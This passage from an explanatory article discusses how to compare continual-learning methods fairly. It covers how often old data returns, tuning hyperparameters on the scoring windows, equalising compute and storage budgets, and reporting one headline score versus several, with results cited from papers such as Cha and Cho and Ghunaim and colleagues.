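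The formula assumes that the final row of the accuracy matrix is typical of every update, but old kinds of e-mail can return at any time and be classified by whichever model is then in service. Averaging all the entries below the diagonal instead gives levels of 78.2, 87.0 and 81.8, and replay overtakes newest-only at about 17%. The assumption hardly matters in this example, but it could on a stream with an unusual last update.

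Old windows may not be equally likely to return. If only material like window 1 comes back, the final accuracies are 68 for newest-only, 88 for replay and 90 for frozen. Replay then overtakes newest-only at 8%, and frozen overtakes replay at 80%.

The operator can estimate q by sampling recent inputs and checking how many resemble older inputs more than those in the latest window. Next-window performance already reflects the old material in the test windows, so q should include only returning material beyond that, such as e-mails from a Christmas rush that the test period missed. Otherwise the same e-mails count twice. The old labels must also still be correct.

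If some failures are unacceptable, ranking methods by their lowest score may be better than ranking them by their average. Suppose the operator requires the final model to classify at least 80% of every earlier window correctly. The lowest scores are 68 for newest-only, 85 for replay and 70 for frozen, so only replay qualifies. If several methods qualified, the operator could pick the one that performs best on the next window.

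### Settings chosen on the windows used for scoring

The fairness of a ranking depends on how the experiment was run. Most methods have settings, or hyperparameters, that someone must choose before training, such as the size of each parameter change or the strength of a penalty against forgetting. Researchers usually run the whole data stream with many settings and report results for the best. An operator can't do this, because the classifier is already in use before the later data arrives.

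*Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018) objected to the practice early on, and *A continual learning survey* (2019) warned that it may give overly optimistic results. The survey proposes tuning only on new data, starting with the strongest protection against forgetting and weakening it until the learner learns the new task well enough.

Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tested how much the usual practice affects rankings. For each method, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, each with five orders of the classes, and kept the best. They then used those settings on a stream with the same number of tasks but different classes. In all, they ran about 8,000 experiments. These are some of the results for photographs of 100 kinds of object in ten tasks:

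| Method and year | Average accuracy, tuning stream | Average accuracy, new stream | Final accuracy, new stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER, 2021 | 72.9% | 77.1% | 70.2% |
| FOSTER, 2022 | 72.0% | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| MEMO, 2022 | 71.3% | 71.4% | 61.9% |
| WA, 2020 | 69.5% | 72.9% | 59.9% |
| BiC, 2019 | 67.3% | 71.8% | 58.8% |

Average accuracy here is accuracy on all classes seen so far, averaged over all updates. By this measure, FOSTER fell from second to sixth among the eight methods with results, while the older WA rose from fourth to second. Cha and Cho conclude that the field has greatly overestimated many recent methods. But FOSTER and MEMO still beat WA and BiC on the new stream by final accuracy, so this conclusion depends partly on the measure.

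Cha and Cho gave every method 30 tuning trials, which may not be equally fair to all. The values they list allow about 5,000 combinations of settings for plain replay and about 50 million for FOSTER, so 30 trials cover a much smaller share of FOSTER's combinations. But the settings they found for FOSTER beat its published ones on the tuning stream, so it wasn't simply badly tuned.

The similarity between the tuning and test streams also matters. Among methods that start from a pretrained network, EASE had a final accuracy of 77.1% on bird photographs with its published settings, against 71.2% for an older method called Adam. When Cha and Cho chose settings on the birds and applied them to ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, EASE scored 62.0% and Adam 72.7%. EASE led again, 75.2% to 70.7%, when they tuned on half of the ImageNet-R classes and tested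 on the other half, in shorter tasks. An operator who tunes on past data from the same stream is closer to this last case.

Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of choosing settings for five replay methods and found that realistic tuning usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Tuning on only the first task lowered final accuracy by an average of less than one point compared with tuning on the whole stream. It also takes much less training. One method has 90 combinations of settings to try, so on a stream of ten tasks it needs about 100 rounds of training on a task instead of about 900.

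Some effects are larger than the average. On one set of photographs, a method called DER++ (unrelated to DER) led another called ESMER by 6.8 points when Lee and colleagues tuned both on the whole stream, but trailed it by one point when they tuned on the first task. They also warn that tuning on the first task will fail if that task gives little information about the later ones.

When a filter's data come in calendar order, the natural solution is to tune the methods on the first few months and score them on the rest. All methods should also be tuned for the same goal. If one researcher tunes a method for next-window performance and another tunes a rival for final accuracy, each method will probably score better on the measure it was tuned for, and readers will learn little about the methods from the disagreement.

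### Unequal computing and storage

Most comparisons let every method finish its update before the next data arrive, however long it takes. In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023) kept the data arriving during updates. A method that needs twice as much computation as plain replay can then update only half as often, and an older version of the model classifies the data that arrive in the meantime. The researchers used the same stream of Flickr photographs as the label-delay tests and chose settings on the first 5% of it.

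| | Computation, relative to plain replay | Next-batch accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 1 | 20.3% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 1.3 | 18.7% |
| Riemannian Walk | 2 | 16.1% |
| PoLRS, which trains three copies of the model | 3 | 13.6% |
| MIR, which picks the stored examples to replay | 2.5 | 11.9% |
| GSS, which picks the examples to store | 6 | 9.1% |

These differences may come partly from the runs of identical labels in this stream, since a method that skips updates has fewer recent labels to copy. Leaving a gap between training and testing would remove the advantage of copying recent labels and could change the ranking.

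In a second test, Ghunaim and colleagues avoided the delay by slowing the stream so that each method could finish every update. Riemannian Walk, the method that Chaudhry and colleagues introduced together with peak-to-final forgetting, then beat plain replay, but it used twice as much computation. When replay used the same amount, through extra training steps, it clearly beat Riemannian Walk. With equal computation, it also beat MIR by 11 points and GSS by 17. These are still next-batch scores, so they don't show which method best retains earlier learning.

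Prabhu and colleagues also fixed the amount of training per step, but let every method store all past data. None of the methods they tested consistently beat simple replay that draws old and new examples at random or equally from each class. On landmark photographs shown in the order they were uploaded, simple replay averaged 35.7% accuracy, while the best version of distillation, the technique behind Learning without Forgetting, reached 26.4%. Distillation needs extra computation at every training step, so it ran for only two thirds as many steps.

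Results also depend on the size of the budget. By the end of the landmark stream, distillation was 11.4 points behind with the smallest budget and 3.9 points behind with one ten times as large. Prabhu and colleagues didn't find a budget at which distillation did better, but because the gap narrowed, a result for one budget may not hold for another.

In the running example, slow updates could change the choice of method. Suppose replay takes so long to train that each new model is deployed one window late, while newest-only is always on time. Newest-only's lead on windows 4 and 5 then grows from 2 points to 7.5. If accuracy on old windows stays the same, replay is the better choice only if q exceeds about 44%, compared with 17% on the same two windows without the delay.

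Storage is harder to compare because methods store different things. In *LibContinual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) measure stored images, features, old models and added parameters in megabytes and allow every method the same total. Under this and other realistic restrictions, such as a single pass through the data, many of the 19 methods they tested did much worse.

Even a method's storage use in megabytes depends on how it is counted. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) puts 20,000 stored photographs at 3,011 MB, dozens of times the size of the network it uses. That figure is for uncompressed images, and ordinary image files would take up much less space. Storage may also be limited by something other than cost, such as privacy rules that forbid a company to keep its customers' e-mails.

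Some recent papers control for these differences. *CLIMB* (2026) gives nearly all methods the same number of training computations and room to store 2,500 images, and marks the results of the one exception as only indicative. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) keeps the number of trainable parameters within 5% where a method allows it, matches the number of training steps where possible, and reports stored data separately.

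Other papers at least report how long each method takes. In the language-model tests of *Forget Forgetting* (2025), plain fine-tuning took about 138 minutes and scored an average of 0.35 on eight text tasks. Replay with the smallest store of old examples took 315 minutes and scored 0.33. With the next larger store, it took 351 minutes and scored 0.40. Even larger stores took longer without scoring higher.

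An operator should base the budget on whatever is scarce, whether training time, money or permission to keep data. A public benchmark should use at least two or three budgets, because its readers have different limits.

### One headline score or several

A single score is useful because the operator has to choose one filter, and a program that tunes settings automatically needs one number to maximize. Fixing the score in advance also keeps researchers from picking whichever measure favors their method. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues call their composite score optional, and think such scores are most meaningful when a research community has agreed on the criteria or when an application makes the weights clear.

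The main argument against a single score is that its weights can't suit readers with different needs. A bank that sees the same kinds of fraud every year needs different weights from a news filter whose old topics rarely return. A single score also hides why a method did badly, and a poorly designed one can give worse predictions a higher score, as the Home Credit contest showed.

New and colleagues therefore report separate measures for retention, transfer in each direction, performance relative to a model trained on one task, and learning speed. Their projects also show that raw scores are hard to average. In a strategy game, one task's score might run from 0 to 200 resources collected and another's from 0 to 10 enemy units defeated, so a plain average would mostly reflect the first. The average in *Forget Forgetting* has a milder form of this problem, because it combines accuracy with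 several measures of how closely a text matches a reference.

For an operator with a single stream, expected accuracy with an estimated q is a reasonable main score, as long as the methods had equal budgets and fair tuning. Benchmark publishers don't know their readers' q, but they can report accuracy on the next window and on earlier windows separately, along with the range of q in which each method wins. In the running example, newest-only wins when q is below 16%, and replay wins above that. Readers can then choose a method if they know roughly how often old data return in their own stream.
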